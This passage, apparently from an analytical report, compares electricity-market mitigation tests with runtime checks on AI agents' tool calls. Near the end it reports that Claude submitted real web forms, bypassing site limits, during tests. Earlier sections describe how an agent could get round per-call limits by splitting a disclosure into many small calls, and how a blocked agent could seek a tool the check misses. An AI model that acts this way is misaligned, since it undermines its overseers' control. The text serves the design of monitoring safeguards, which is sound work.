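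More exact approval procedures have the same limit. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a way to tie an approval to one exact action and to a structured record of the user's intent, but states that the method cannot establish whether the record matches what the user meant.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that if two histories look the same to a monitor but call for different answers, the monitor can't be right about both. For example, if an engineer tells a colleague over lunch that the agent may use the production database, the logs don't record the permission, so no analysis of them can reveal it. Approvals also have to name the task they cover, or the monitor may apply them to a different task.

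Some costs in electricity markets are also hard to estimate. A battery's costs, for example, depend on a forecast. Estimating what an agent should normally do is more like estimating a battery's costs than a gas plant's. When several actions are reasonable, a company could define a range of acceptable behavior and ask the user about anything outside it, instead of trying to identify a single correct action.

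### When the model changes

A plant's efficiency usually changes slowly, but a company can replace an agent's model overnight. The new model may use different tools or split the same job into more steps. If the company used New York's 90-day window and the agent did the same amount of work each day, the old model would supply most of the history for the first 45 days after the switch.

The closest evidence concerns new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools from their detectors, detectors that had done better on familiar tools did worse than the others once the share of calls to known tools dropped to about half. This happened mainly because the detectors had never encountered an unknown tool in training, and hiding some tool names during training largely fixed the problem. The experiment did not test a model update, which could change an agent's behavior even if its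 tools stayed the same.

Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that applies to one version of an agent, so a new version needs new tests. The certificate is only as reliable as those tests, and in their trial the best method of generating test cases covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements.

Unlike a grid operator, a company can rehearse. Before switching models, it could run the new one on several hundred past tasks in a closed copy of its systems, have staff review the results, and use the accepted runs as the model's first history. Until the model has a record of real work, the company could rely more on task estimates and agreed scopes, because the request and the rules stay the same when the model changes. New York's rules are generous to new plants, but stricter limits at the start make more sense for a new model.

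Task estimates can still change if the company updates the model that writes them. Shi and colleagues tried several models in that role. The share of successful attacks stayed below 5% with all of them and was 1% with the best.

### When the peers are copies

Pooling works for power plants partly because the plants have different owners, equipment and histories, so one plant's odd bids stand out. A thousand agents that run the same model are closer to one plant counted a thousand times. If the model tends to use the production password as a shortcut, that behavior will look normal in the pooled data, and adding more copies will make the estimate look more reliable without correcting it.

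A pool of runs from several models can still depend heavily on one of them. The AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used came from five models, but one version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked runs.

Giving each model equal weight would help. Suppose a pool contains 900 runs by one model, which takes the shortcut 80% of the time, and 25 runs by each of four others, which take it 4% of the time. The shortcut looks normal if its rate is calculated across all 1,000 runs (72.4%), but unusual if the five models' rates are averaged (19.2%). Equal weighting requires data on how other developers' models handle the same task, which a company that uses only one supplier would have to generate itself. It also fails if the models share the fault, for instance because they learned from similar code.

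## The impact test: what would change if the action were replaced

A bid that fails the conduct test may have no effect on what anyone pays. If a plant bids $150 while plants that cost less than $40 cover all demand, the $150 plant stays idle, and the clearing price is the same as if it had bid $40. The impact test identifies such cases so that the operator does not mitigate them. NYISO's rules allow mitigation only if the seller's conduct materially changes a price or substantially raises certain side payments.

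### Clearing the market twice

In New England's real-time market, the software calculates two prices at the plant's location, one using the bids as submitted and one with every bid that failed the conduct test replaced by its reference level. The difference is the price impact. A pivotal company's bid fails the impact test if the first price exceeds the second by more than $100/MWh or 200%, whichever is lower. In a cut-off area, the limit is $25/MWh or 50%.

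Suppose a pivotal company's 100 MW plant has a reference level of $40 and fails the conduct test if it bids more than $140. The operator needs 150 MW in total from this plant and a competitor of the same size that bids $60. If the plant bids $40, it runs in full, the competitor supplies the other 50 MW, and the price is $60. A 200% increase would be $120, so the $100 limit applies, and the price can reach $160 without the bid failing the impact test.

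| Plant's bid | Conduct test | Price with the bid | Price with the reference level | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $135 | Passes | $135 | Not needed | – | Bid stands |
| $150 | Fails | $150 | $60 | $90 | Bid stands |
| $170 | Fails | $170 | $60 | $110 | Bid becomes $40 |

If the plant bids $150, it sells only 50 MW but makes $5,500 an hour above its running costs. If it bids $170, the software cuts the bid, the price falls to $60, and the plant makes $2,000 an hour on 100 MW. The impact test has in effect raised the plant's highest safe bid from $140 to $160.

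The plant has this extra room only because its competitor's bid is higher than the plant's reference level. If the plant also set the price in the second calculation, that price would be $40, and the limit would be 200% above it, or $120. Any bid that failed the conduct test and set the price would then fail the impact test too. Under New England's limits this is true at every reference level, so the plants that fail the conduct test but pass the impact test are mainly those whose bids don't set the price, or whose competitors would keep it high anyway.

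New York's general limit is the same as New England's. In New York's congested areas, the conduct tolerance formula also sets the impact limit, which is $35.58 in the earlier Albany example. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* describes a different formula at MISO, the central US operator, for areas where lines are often full. MISO divides the yearly fixed cost of a new plant by the number of constrained hours, up to 2,000. If a new plant has a fixed cost of $60,000 per MW each year and lines are full for 1,000 hours, the limit is $60, because a price increase of that size in all of those hours would just cover the plant's fixed cost.

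Very low limits can cause problems. In New England's day-ahead market for reserves, the impact limit is $3/MWh when the expected cost of settling the seller's obligation is zero, but it drops below $3 when that cost is slightly above zero, so a small rise in the seller's expected cost makes the test stricter. In July 2026, ISO New England proposed a minimum that would keep the limit from falling below $3.

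A large price impact doesn't prove that a seller abused its position. When the three-plant town wants 320 MW and has only 300, replacing plant C's $500 bid with $35 leaves the price at $500 because buyers are competing for too little power, so the test correctly passes the bid. But if the town wants 290 MW, the same replacement lowers the price to $35, even if C's high bid reflected a real risk of breaking down and having to buy expensive replacement power. In the 2005 appeals court decision reprinted by FindLaw, the judges noted that FERC did not claim the tests could tell scarcity from market power.

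### Shortcuts and exceptions

ISO New England's 2025 rules define the price impact for cut-off areas in the day-ahead auction as the difference between the price at the plant's location and the price at the Hub, rather than using a second calculation. An area counts as cut off only if that difference is more than $25, and the impact limit is never more than $25. Every plant that reaches this impact test therefore fails it, so whether the software cuts the bid depends only on the conduct test.

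The shortcut can attribute a price to a bid that did not cause it. Suppose the Hub price is $40 and a plant that honestly bids its high costs sets a local price of $70. Plant C, with a reference level of $35, bids $61 and runs at full output. Replacing its bid with the reference level would leave the local price at $70, but the rule counts an impact of $30 and cuts the bid. The mistake does little harm here, since C still runs at full output and receives $70.

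The real-time rules exempt bids that seem unable to affect the price. One exemption covers a part of a bid that is below both calculated prices, because the operator would use that output either way. Another covers a part above both prices that the operator has not used.

Taken literally, the exemption for unused output has a gap. Suppose one company owns A, B and a third 100 MW plant, D, which costs $40 to run. The town needs 250 MW, and the only other plant burns oil at a cost of $200. If D bids $600, the oil plant runs instead and the price is $200, rather than the $40 it would be if D bid its cost. The company gains $32,000 an hour on A and B, but under the rule D's bid has no price impact, because D is idle and its bid is above both prices. New England's external monitor calculates an output gap afterwards, which would show D's 100 MW as idle, profitable capacity. The operator's internal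 monitor can also ask FERC for permission to act on abuse that doesn't trigger the thresholds.

### Testing bids singly or together

Return to the busy hour in the three-plant town, when demand is 250 MW. B has a reference level of $30 and bids $140, and C has a reference level of $35 and bids $500. Both bids fail the conduct test. The clearing price depends on which of them the software replaces:

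| Bids replaced | Clearing price |
|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| B's | $500 |
| C's | $140 |
| Both | $35 |

If the software replaces one bid at a time, B passes the test because the price stays at $500 without B's markup. C fails because removing its markup lowers the price by $360. But once the software has cut C's bid, B sets the price at $140, four times the competitive level. The software would catch B only if it ran the test again with C's bid already lowered.

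Repeating the test would still not help in the earlier case where B and C both bid $500. The software would have to try combinations of bids, and 20 suspect bids have more than a million. Replacing all the suspect bids at once takes one extra calculation. New England's real-time test does this, and *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization* describes MISO's rule the same way, although the paper's own formula replaces one generator's bid at a time.

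Joint testing measures the combined effect of the suspect bids, so it can't separate their individual contributions. In the example, B's share of the $465 difference would be zero if B were tested alone and $105 if it were tested with C already cut. Either figure is defensible. An operator that only wants to restore a competitive price doesn't have to choose between them, but it would have to if it wanted to fine each seller according to the harm it caused.

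### Why a grid operator can run the test

An impact test depends on a counterfactual, an outcome that would have occurred under different conditions. Counterfactuals are usually hard to establish, but in an electricity auction a program computes the price, and the operator owns that program and holds all of its inputs. NYISO's rules require it to use its own scheduling and dispatch models for the test. Fusar Bassini and colleagues point out that mitigation is part of the software that clears the market.

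The second calculation keeps everyone else's bids the same. This is reasonable because the software replaces bids after bidding has closed, so competitors can't respond. If the reference levels are right, the second price is the one the auction would have produced.

The calculation is much harder to use after the fact. In December 2004, during a dispute over how to compensate sellers for wrongly cut bids, NYISO told FERC that it could find the correct past price only by rerunning the entire market, which it called "difficult, infeasible" and beyond the scope of the remedy. FERC's 2005 order records that the power company Dynegy wanted such a rerun. A new price would have changed what every seller and buyer owed for that hour, long after the plants had run.

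Side payments are easier to correct later than prices. Operators make these guarantee payments to plants whose sales don't cover the costs in their bids. Suppose a plant's bid implies costs of $10,000 for the day and it earns $8,000, so it receives $2,000. At its reference levels, the costs would be $9,000 and the payment $1,000. The bid has raised the payment by 100%, which is within New York's general limit of 200% but exceeds the 50% limit for congested areas. NYISO normally posts the results of this test for the real-time market two days later, since it can correct one plant's payment without changing anyone else's price.

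### Projecting the result of a tool call

A runtime check can work out the result of an agent's tool call before letting the call take effect. This is similar to speculative execution, in which computer processors often start work on an instruction before it is clear whether the program will need it, and throw the result away if it doesn't.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the cycle:

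1. The software holds the tool call.
2. It projects the state that the system would be in after the call.
3. It compares that state with a written policy.
4. If the state would break the policy, it blocks the call, discards the projection and gives the agent feedback. Otherwise it runs the tool and updates its record.

In the second step, the software uses a simplified record of the system, such as which files contain confidential data, instead of running the tool. It has a rule for how each tool changes that record. For example, a copy of a confidential file is confidential, and a merged file is confidential if either source was. A redacted file is confidential only if the original was and the redaction failed.

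Often the check can't be sure of the facts, because it relies on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to guess whether a message is confidential. Suppose an agent wants to send an outside service a summary based on two messages, and the policy forbids this if either message refers to a certain company. The classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message refers to the company and a 25% chance that the second does. If the check applies a 50% limit to each message separately, both pass.

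The chance that at least one message refers to the company depends on how the two possibilities are related. If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75), or about 59%. If they never occur together, it is 45% + 25%, or 70%. If the second message refers to the company only when the first one does, it is 45%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the highest figure that fits the available information, so their check blocks the call. As with B's and C's bids, testing each risk separately misses the combined risk.

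The same method works over several steps. In another example, an agent has to redact file A, combine it with file B, and email the result to a supplier. The chance that a file contains confidential data is 90% for A and 20% for B, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. In the worst case, every failure happens when A is confidential and B is not, so the risk is 10% + 20%, or 30%. If the three events were independent, the risk would be 27.2%. A company that blocks actions with a disclosure risk of 30% or more would stop the email if it used the worst-case figure but allow it if it assumed independence.

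When an agent repeats a step, assuming that the failures are independent can make the risk look much lower than it is. A redaction tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again. If the tool fails 10% of the time, the risk after two runs may still be 10%, rather than the 1% that independence would imply.

The company also has to estimate the tool's failure rate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing the tool on documents with known answers and using a cautious upper limit on the failure rate. By their formula, if a tool makes no mistakes in 100 trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is still almost 3%.

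### How well the projection performs

Calculating the worst case exactly quickly becomes too slow, because each additional fact doubles the number of possible states. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that can overstate the risk but that they prove never understates it. They tested it on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, 197 from Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 from ATBench, and compared it with a check that applies a separate limit to each fact and one that assumes independence. The table gives the share of excessively risky actions that each method blocked when the overall risk limit was 20%, 50% and 80%.

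| Method | Intercode, 20% | Intercode, 50% | Intercode, 80% | ATBench, 20% | ATBench, 50% | ATBench, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case approximation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate limits | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% | 83.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Assumed independence | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% | 88.4% | 91.9% | 78.7% |

At least 98% of the approximation's blocks were correct at every limit. The approximation took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, fast enough to run while a tool call waits.

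These figures measure how closely the approximation matches the exact calculation, and are weak evidence of how many real leaks it would prevent. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and counted an action as too risky if the exact worst case was over the limit. They left out complicated runs because the exact calculation was infeasible for them. The Intercode runs contained no disclosures, so the researchers added one to the end of each.

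The worst case also becomes less useful as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 40 files, each with a 3% chance of containing confidential data, the worst-case risk reaches 100%, and the check will block the result whatever the files contain. Information about how the risks are related can help. With the information that confidential files tended to occur together, the approximation produced lower estimates. The method that assumed independence could not use this information, and only 61% of its blocks on Intercode were correct at the 20% limit.

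A more basic limitation is that someone has to write a rule for each tool. This is easy for a command that copies files but impractical for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. Even some of the simple Intercode commands were ambiguous, and the researchers had to model them by hand. If a rule omits one of a tool's effects, an attacker may be able to exploit that effect without changing the projected state.

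This check compares one projected state with a policy. An impact test like a grid operator's would instead compare two projected states, one with the agent's call and one with the reference behavior. In the email example, the reference behavior might be to send only file B, with a 20% risk. Including A adds 10 percentage points, and the company could limit that increase. If the supplier already has both files, the comparison would also show that sending them again discloses nothing new, whereas a policy based only on the outgoing file would block the email.

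### Rehearsal, prediction and undoing

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. A file-cleaning tool might list 4,000 files it would delete, and a check could compare that list with the 12 temporary files the user mentioned. This is close to the grid operator's second calculation, because the software that produces the effect also predicts it. But it only works if the tool has a dry-run mode and the files don't change before the real run.

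A sandbox is a closed copy of a system where the agent's call actually runs. It can reveal the effects of a program that nobody has described in advance, which is the case where Solko-Breslin and colleagues' rules are weakest. If run in a sandbox, EPISTEME's before-and-after comparison of a project's files would show the changes before they reached the real project. The copy does not include systems that other people run. A harmless stand-in for a bank, like those Li and colleagues used for outside commands, can show that the agent requested a payment but not whether the payee is a fraud.

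Transactions let a call change the real system provisionally. A database can apply a set of changes, check the result, and either make them permanent or restore the old values. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to agents that repair cloud software. If a group of commands leaves the service in worse condition, the system undoes the whole group and tries again. On two benchmarks, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents. Cloud repair suits the method unusually well because the software can measure the service's condition and reverse most configuration changes.

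When an action can't be tried on a copy or undone, a language model can predict its consequences. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to simulate the results of tool calls. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way could happen with real tools. That was useful for finding problems before release, but a runtime check with the same accuracy would often stop an agent because of a consequence that couldn't happen. Current models are much stronger, but they still can't predict facts they have no access to, such as whether last night's backup worked.

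### Side-effect measures

AI safety researchers studied a similar comparison before language-model agents were common. They wanted agents trained by trial and error to finish a task without breaking things left out of the task description, such as a vase in the way of a cleaning robot. They measured how much an action changed the world compared with some baseline, and subtracted a penalty for that change from the agent's score.

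In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalized an agent for making states unreachable. In its simplest form, the penalty is the share of possible states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach after its action. Suppose a file can be in its folder, in the recycle bin or permanently deleted. An agent that moves the file to the bin can still reach all three states, so the penalty is zero. If it permanently deletes the file, it can no longer reach the other two, so the penalty is two thirds.

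*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares how well an agent could pursue a set of unrelated goals after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the size of the difference in either direction, so gaining abilities counts as well as losing them. Relative reachability would not penalize an agent for fetching a production password, because that closes off no options, but attainable utility preservation would if one of the goals depended on access to customer records.

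Both measures depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent stops a person from eating sushi because the sushi was there at the start. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent sent to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

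The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. But it gives the agent no reason to clean up. If an agent opens a firewall to install an update, the open firewall becomes part of the baseline for the next step, so closing it earns no credit.

Grid operators compare a bid with a normal bid rather than with no bid. In the town's busy hour, removing C would leave 50 MW of demand unmet, so even its $500 bid would look like a benefit. A payroll agent raises the same problem. Paying 300 employees has a large effect compared with doing nothing, but no effect compared with the payroll the company approved. Using the approved payroll as the baseline also makes a payment to a 301st person stand out. Both examples give a strong reason to use reference behavior as the baseline, as long as the company can estimate it.

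Later work extended the measures to larger settings. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that a single randomly generated goal was enough for an agent to avoid many side effects in a simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Krakovna and colleagues returned to the baseline problem the same year in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They proposed rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that would also have been possible under the baseline. Both papers used simulated worlds whose rules the researchers controlled, but there is no list of possible states for a company's email, accounts and customers.

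### Effects with no common unit

The effects of an agent's calls have no common unit like dollars per megawatt-hour, but an impact test can set a separate limit for each kind of effect. New York has separate limits for prices and for guarantee payments, and a bid can fail either one. A company could likewise set separate limits on the extra money spent, records disclosed and files lost compared with reference behavior.

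Separate limits on each kind of harm don't help when an action reduces one harm by causing another. Suppose an agent shuts down a server during a break-in, which interrupts service for 2,000 customers but may protect 50,000 records. The projection can provide both numbers, but someone has to decide which matters more, either in a rule written beforehand or when the agent requests the action.

### Harm that arrives later

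The market test checks whether a bid changes the price in the same hour or interval. If a test of an agent's calls checked only one step ahead, it would pass a change to a supplier's bank details, because no money moves yet. If the accounting system shows that a $40,000 invoice is due on the 30th, the software could project the accounts to that date twice, first with the old details and then with the new ones. The second projection would show $40,000 going to an account that the company has never paid.

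Projecting a later effect works when the effect follows from a schedule or a program. The projection becomes a guess when the effect depends on people, such as whether a rude email will lose a customer. In those cases, a company could limit the action itself, for example by requiring an employee to approve any email to a major customer.

### Disclosures

Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the test has to finish before the data leaves. The test itself can disclose data if a sandboxed program sends a real query containing a customer's name to an outside service. A sandbox for confidential work therefore needs its outside connections cut or replaced with stand-ins.

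Solko-Breslin and colleagues' file example suggests a way to limit the number of tests. While the agent redacts, merges and copies files inside the company, the software only updates its record. It applies the test when the agent tries to send the result outside. This saves time and lets the agent repair a mistake, such as by redacting the file again with a different tool. The approach depends on the software having a complete list of the routes by which data can leave, including web searches and error reports.

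### Many small actions

Joint testing in electricity markets covers only bids that have already failed the conduct test. If ten pivotal companies each bid $99 above a reference level of $40, all ten bids pass, and the software never calculates their combined effect on the price. If the limit is 100 customer records per call, an agent could exploit the same weakness by sending 50 per call. After 200 calls, it would have disclosed 10,000 records without failing a test.

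The stepwise baseline makes this worse in a pass-or-fail check, because each disclosure becomes part of the normal state for the next call. In the side-effect research, the penalties at least added up over the whole run. A runtime check could get a similar result by comparing the current state with the state that reference behavior would have produced since the task began. If the task called for sending 200 records, the fifth call would exceed that number by bringing the total to 250.

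With a baseline fixed at the start, an honest agent's work will differ more from the estimate the longer the task runs. A limit loose enough for a week of legitimate work may be far too loose for a single call. A company could run both comparisons, with a tight limit on what one call can change and a separate limit on the total change since the task began. It would also have to carry the total over when an agent splits one job into several tasks, because otherwise the total would reset to zero with each new task.

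## Legitimate bids that were cut, and what follows a failed test

When a bid fails the tests, the grid operator's software replaces it with the reference level and the auction continues. The plant still sells its power and receives the clearing price. A wrongful cut therefore costs somebody money but seldom interrupts anyone's electricity.

In the earlier example of a cut-off area, suppose a jump in the gas price raises plant C's cost overnight from $35 to $125 per MWh while its reference level stays at $35. In the busy hour, C bids its true cost of $125, fails the tests, and has its bid cut to $35. The town still gets its 250 MW, but the clearing price is $35 instead of $125. C loses $90 on each of its 50 MWh, or $4,500, while A and B together receive $18,000 less than they should. If the software had rejected C's bid instead of cutting it, the town would have been 50 MW short.

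FERC pointed out in 2005 that a wrongful cut can make a plant produce more than its owner wants to sell at the reduced price. Service is more likely to suffer when sellers expect a cut and change their plans to avoid it. That possibility was central to the court case that ended automated mitigation in most of New York.

### Edison Mission and the problem of scarcity

Edison Mission, an independent power producer, challenged the automated procedure outside New York City. It argued that high bids there came from temporary shortages, not market power. Cutting those bids would take away income that plants earn in a shortage and discourage companies from building new ones. The tests could not rule this out, because a bid that reflects a shortage can fail both.

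Edison Mission could point to NYISO's own expert, the economist David Patton, who had acknowledged that the market outside the city was workably competitive. FERC replied that Patton also backed the automated procedure, so he must have expected occasional market power. The judges wrote, in the decision reprinted by FindLaw, that this "isn't much of an answer" because if a market is workably competitive, scarcity may explain most or even all of the bids that trigger mitigation.

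Edison Mission's main example was August 9, 2001, a day of extreme scarcity. Day-ahead prices averaged $762/MWh in the six most expensive hours, well below New York's $1,000 cap. The automated procedure was never triggered. Abram Klein, an expert for the company, argued that sellers had held their bids down because they knew about the procedure and feared its penalties. The judges found this plausible and noted that FERC had not contradicted it.

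The example is weak evidence, because even a severe shortage doesn't have to push prices up to the cap, and nobody can observe what the sellers would have bid without the procedure. If Klein was right, though, a count of cut bids understates the effect of mitigation, because it leaves out bids that sellers were afraid to make.

FERC said Edison Mission had no evidence that the procedure kept prices below competitive levels. It also argued that if the markets outside the city were competitive, the procedure should not be triggered. This seemed to the judges to deny that scarcity can raise prices in a competitive market. Finally, FERC argued that it had approved the procedure only for a limited period while it gathered data. But the approval had no end date, and the judges observed that an agency can reconsider any of its rules.

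In January 2005 the court vacated FERC's orders. It accepted that the procedure might protect consumers but said FERC had not shown that it would do more good than harm. The court did not find that the software had cut legitimate bids. A clarification in March limited the ruling to the area outside New York City. In June, FERC's *Order on Remand* (2005) gave NYISO 15 days to remove the automated procedure outside the city. FERC made no further attempt to justify it. The automated checks inside the city, where full transmission lines limit competition, stayed in place.

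### Dynegy and the reference level that nobody entered

On August 10, 2001, the day after Klein's example, NYISO's software cut valid bids because of a clerical failure. Dynegy and NYISO's market monitoring staff had just negotiated new reference levels for two generating units at Dynegy's Roseton plant. FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Arbitration Award* (2004) recounts that NYISO did not update the software, which compared Dynegy's bids with the old levels and lowered the bids for the units' highest output for 11 hours that day.

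NYISO admitted the error and calculated that it owed Dynegy $12,687.97, while Dynegy claimed $895,596. FERC had promised in June 2001 that a wrongly mitigated seller would receive its "full bid", but had not defined the term. In a July 2001 bulletin, NYISO said the seller would get the difference between its bid and the clearing price, times the megawatts the unit supplied.

The two sides disagreed about which megawatts to count. Suppose a 100 MW plant bids $50 for its first 60 MW and $210 for the last 40. The correct reference level for the last 40 MW is $200, but the software still uses an old reference level of $80 and cuts that part of the bid to match. The clearing price is $160, so for one hour the plant produces all 100 MW when it should have produced only 60.

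| Method | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dynegy's reading of the bulletin | 100 MWh × ($210 − $160) | $5,000 |
| NYISO's reading of the bulletin | 40 MWh × ($210 − $160) | $2,000 |
| Formula adopted in 2005 | 40 MWh × ($200 − $160) | $1,600 |

NYISO's reading makes better economic sense. The plant was willing to sell its first 60 MW for $50 and received $160, so it lost money only on the last 40 MW. In October 2002 the arbitrator conceded that Dynegy's method included a windfall but still awarded the full $895,596, writing that "the risk lies with the party making the error." The bulletin's wording was clear, and sellers were entitled to rely on it.

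FERC upheld the decision in November 2004, more than three years after the mistake. It ordered a smaller payment because Dynegy had used the wrong bids for one unit in six of the hours, when it had been paid at least its actual bid for that unit. FERC also told NYISO to submit its compensation method for approval, so that sellers could comment on it.

The formula that FERC accepted in March 2005 is:

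payment = energy wrongly mitigated × (lower of the original bid and the correct reference level − clearing price)

The payment is zero if the clearing price is higher than the figure it is subtracted from. In the example, the plant gets nothing for the last $10 of its $210 bid, even though the bid would have passed a conduct test that used the correct reference level.

Other power producers objected that bids for a plant's highest output also cover the risk that the plant will break down and the producer will have to buy replacement power. They wanted the full bid applied to the plant's entire output. FERC answered that this would create a separate, higher price for one seller at the expense of New York's electricity customers.

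That answer works when the cut bid would not have set the clearing price, which NYISO said was the case for Dynegy. It works less well for the town, where C's $125 bid would have set the price. If $125 were the correct reference level, the formula would repay C its $4,500, but A and B would recover none of their $18,000.

### Gas prices that outran the limits

Dynegy's problem affected one company on one day, but a sudden rise in gas prices can make many reference levels wrong at once. Such rises usually come during cold spells, when grid operators most need the plants. Sellers can report higher fuel costs, but a hard limit elsewhere in the rules may still prevent them from including those costs in their bids.

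In January 2014, gas prices in parts of the mid-Atlantic rose above $120 per MMBtu. A plant that burns 10 MMBtu per MWh would have paid more than $1,200 per MWh for fuel alone, but PJM, the region's grid operator, capped bids at $1,000 per MWh. The cap was separate from the mitigation tests, but it also applied to the cost-based bids that PJM uses as reference levels. Sellers with capacity obligations had to offer their power, and PJM's *Offer Cap Review Problem Statement* (2014) notes that this duty had never been in potential conflict with the cap before.

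Some owners responded by declaring their plants out of service, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM Energy Offer Cap Increase for 2014/2015 Winter* (2015). Utility Dive reported that PJM later told FERC this "was never the intent of the offer cap". The limit on bids had therefore reduced supply during an emergency, though it is unclear by how much. FERC's *Winter 2013-2014 Operations and Market Performance in RTOs and ISOs* (2014), a staff presentation, attributes that winter's outages mainly to mechanical failures, the cold and fuel problems. No grid operator had to cut off customers with guaranteed service.

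FERC granted temporary waivers to PJM, New York and California. *Gas Price Spikes Cause Electricity Market Rule Changes* (Inside Energy & Environment, 2014) describes two remedies. One kept the $1,000 limit and repaid higher costs through side payments. The other, in PJM, let justified bids above $1,000 set the clearing price. The highest cost-based bid that winter was $1,725 per MWh. Under the first remedy, that plant would receive $1,000 plus a $725 side payment, and every other seller would receive $1,000. Under the second, every seller would receive $1,725. The second remedy costs buyers far more in that hour, but it also shows them what the last megawatt cost and rewards plants that can run on cheaper fuel.

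California's day-ahead auction calculated start-up costs, and some of the bids that replace mitigated ones, from gas prices published two days before the power was due. This lag caused trouble on February 6, 2014, when gas cost about 300% more than the published price. To remedy this, FERC's *Order Granting Waiver* (2014) let the grid operator recalculate start-up and minimum-output costs afterwards if the latest gas price was at least 150% of the old one.

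Sellers complained that they would still lose money on smaller spikes. If a plant needs 1,000 MMBtu of gas to start and the price rises from $5 to $7, it pays $2,000 more than the software assumes and recovers none of it. If the price rises to $8 instead, the correction applies. FERC accepted the threshold as a temporary measure. It also rejected the idea that buyers are legally harmed when more accurate cost estimates raise what they pay.

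FERC adopted a lasting rule in November 2016. *Offer Caps in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2016) caps each bid at $1,000 or the plant's verified cost, whichever is higher. Verified bids can set the clearing price up to $2,000, and side payments cover costs above that. NYISO had not yet put the change into effect when severe cold returned around the new year of 2018, so it had to ask for another waiver (FERC, 2018).

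Suppose an oil plant in New England has fuel for one more day. It costs $200 per MWh to run, and its owner expects to sell power for $500 later in the week. The opportunity cost justifies a bid of about $500 today, but if the software would cut that bid to $200, the owner can't use the price to save the fuel. ISO New England's *Winter 2026 Quarterly Markets Report* (2026) explains that the risk of mitigation kept sellers from including such costs in the winter of 2018, and the operator had to order some oil plants to limit their output. Since then, the region's internal monitor has added the value of saved oil to reference levels.

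A 19-day cold spell in early 2026 tested the change severely. New England's gas price reached a record $122 per MMBtu, and some sellers asked the monitor to accept fuel prices of up to $400. In New York, NYISO (2026) reported gas at $50 to $200. New England's monitor allowed bids above $1,000 on nine days. It estimates that adding the value of saved oil preserved 433 gigawatt-hours of oil-fired generation over the winter, about two and a half days of output at the highest daily rate. This time the operator did not have to order any plants to save fuel.

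Mitigation still rose, from 188 asset-hours in the previous winter to 843. The main cause was a new transmission line from Quebec, which sent so much power into Maine that the lines from Maine to New Hampshire were often full. Plants on the other side of those lines then counted as in a cut-off area. High fuel prices probably added to the total. In a cut-off area, the tolerance is never more than $25. A typical gas plant burns 7.8 MMBtu per MWh, so when gas is $5 per MMBtu, its fuel costs $39 per MWh and the tolerance is about half of that. When gas is $122, fuel costs about $950, and an error of less than 3% in the gas price uses up the whole $25. The monitor did not say how many of the cuts were mistakes.

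Looser limits would also have a drawback. In an opinion published by CAISO (2014), California's grid operator, an expert committee warned that rules have to follow changing fuel costs without letting sellers with local market power inflate those costs.

### Five ways to respond to an agent's failed check

A company that checks an AI agent's tool calls has more choices than a grid operator. Its software can block a call, hold it, replace it with a safer one, pass it to a person, or let it go ahead and undo it later. The company would face this choice if, for example, an invoice agent tried to pay $40,000 to an account the company had never used, and the check didn't show whether the account belonged to a new supplier or a criminal.

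| Response | If the payment is legitimate | If it is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The supplier goes unpaid | The money stays, but the agent may try another route |
| Hold for a day | The supplier gets its money late | Someone has a day to investigate |
| Replace with a saved draft | The agent may record the bill as paid when it isn't | The money stays unless someone sends the draft |
| Escalate to an employee | The supplier waits for a decision | The result depends on how closely the employee looks |
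| Allow and roll back | The supplier gets its money on time | The criminal may already have withdrawn it |

Blocking makes most sense when a mistake would be permanent. It works better if the agent learns which rule it broke, as it does in RATION, the check based on counting actions. Otherwise, the agent may repeat the call or look for a tool that the check doesn't cover.

Holding a call is useful only if something will happen in the meantime, such as someone phoning the supplier. The harm from waiting also varies with the action. A payment can usually wait until the morning, but shutting down a server during a break-in is urgent.

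Escalation brings in someone who may know things the software doesn't, but that person may stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which they no longer look closely at what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. But an employee who has just approved 50 routine calls is poorly prepared to notice a wrong account number in the next one.

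Rolling back avoids delay, but it works only if the company controls everything the call affected. The cloud-repair agent STRATUS can undo a group of commands because they change only the company's own systems. A company can't undo a form submitted on another organization's website, because it can't remove the form from that organization's inbox and staff may already have read it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude submitted real forms on websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

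### No equivalent of a reference bid

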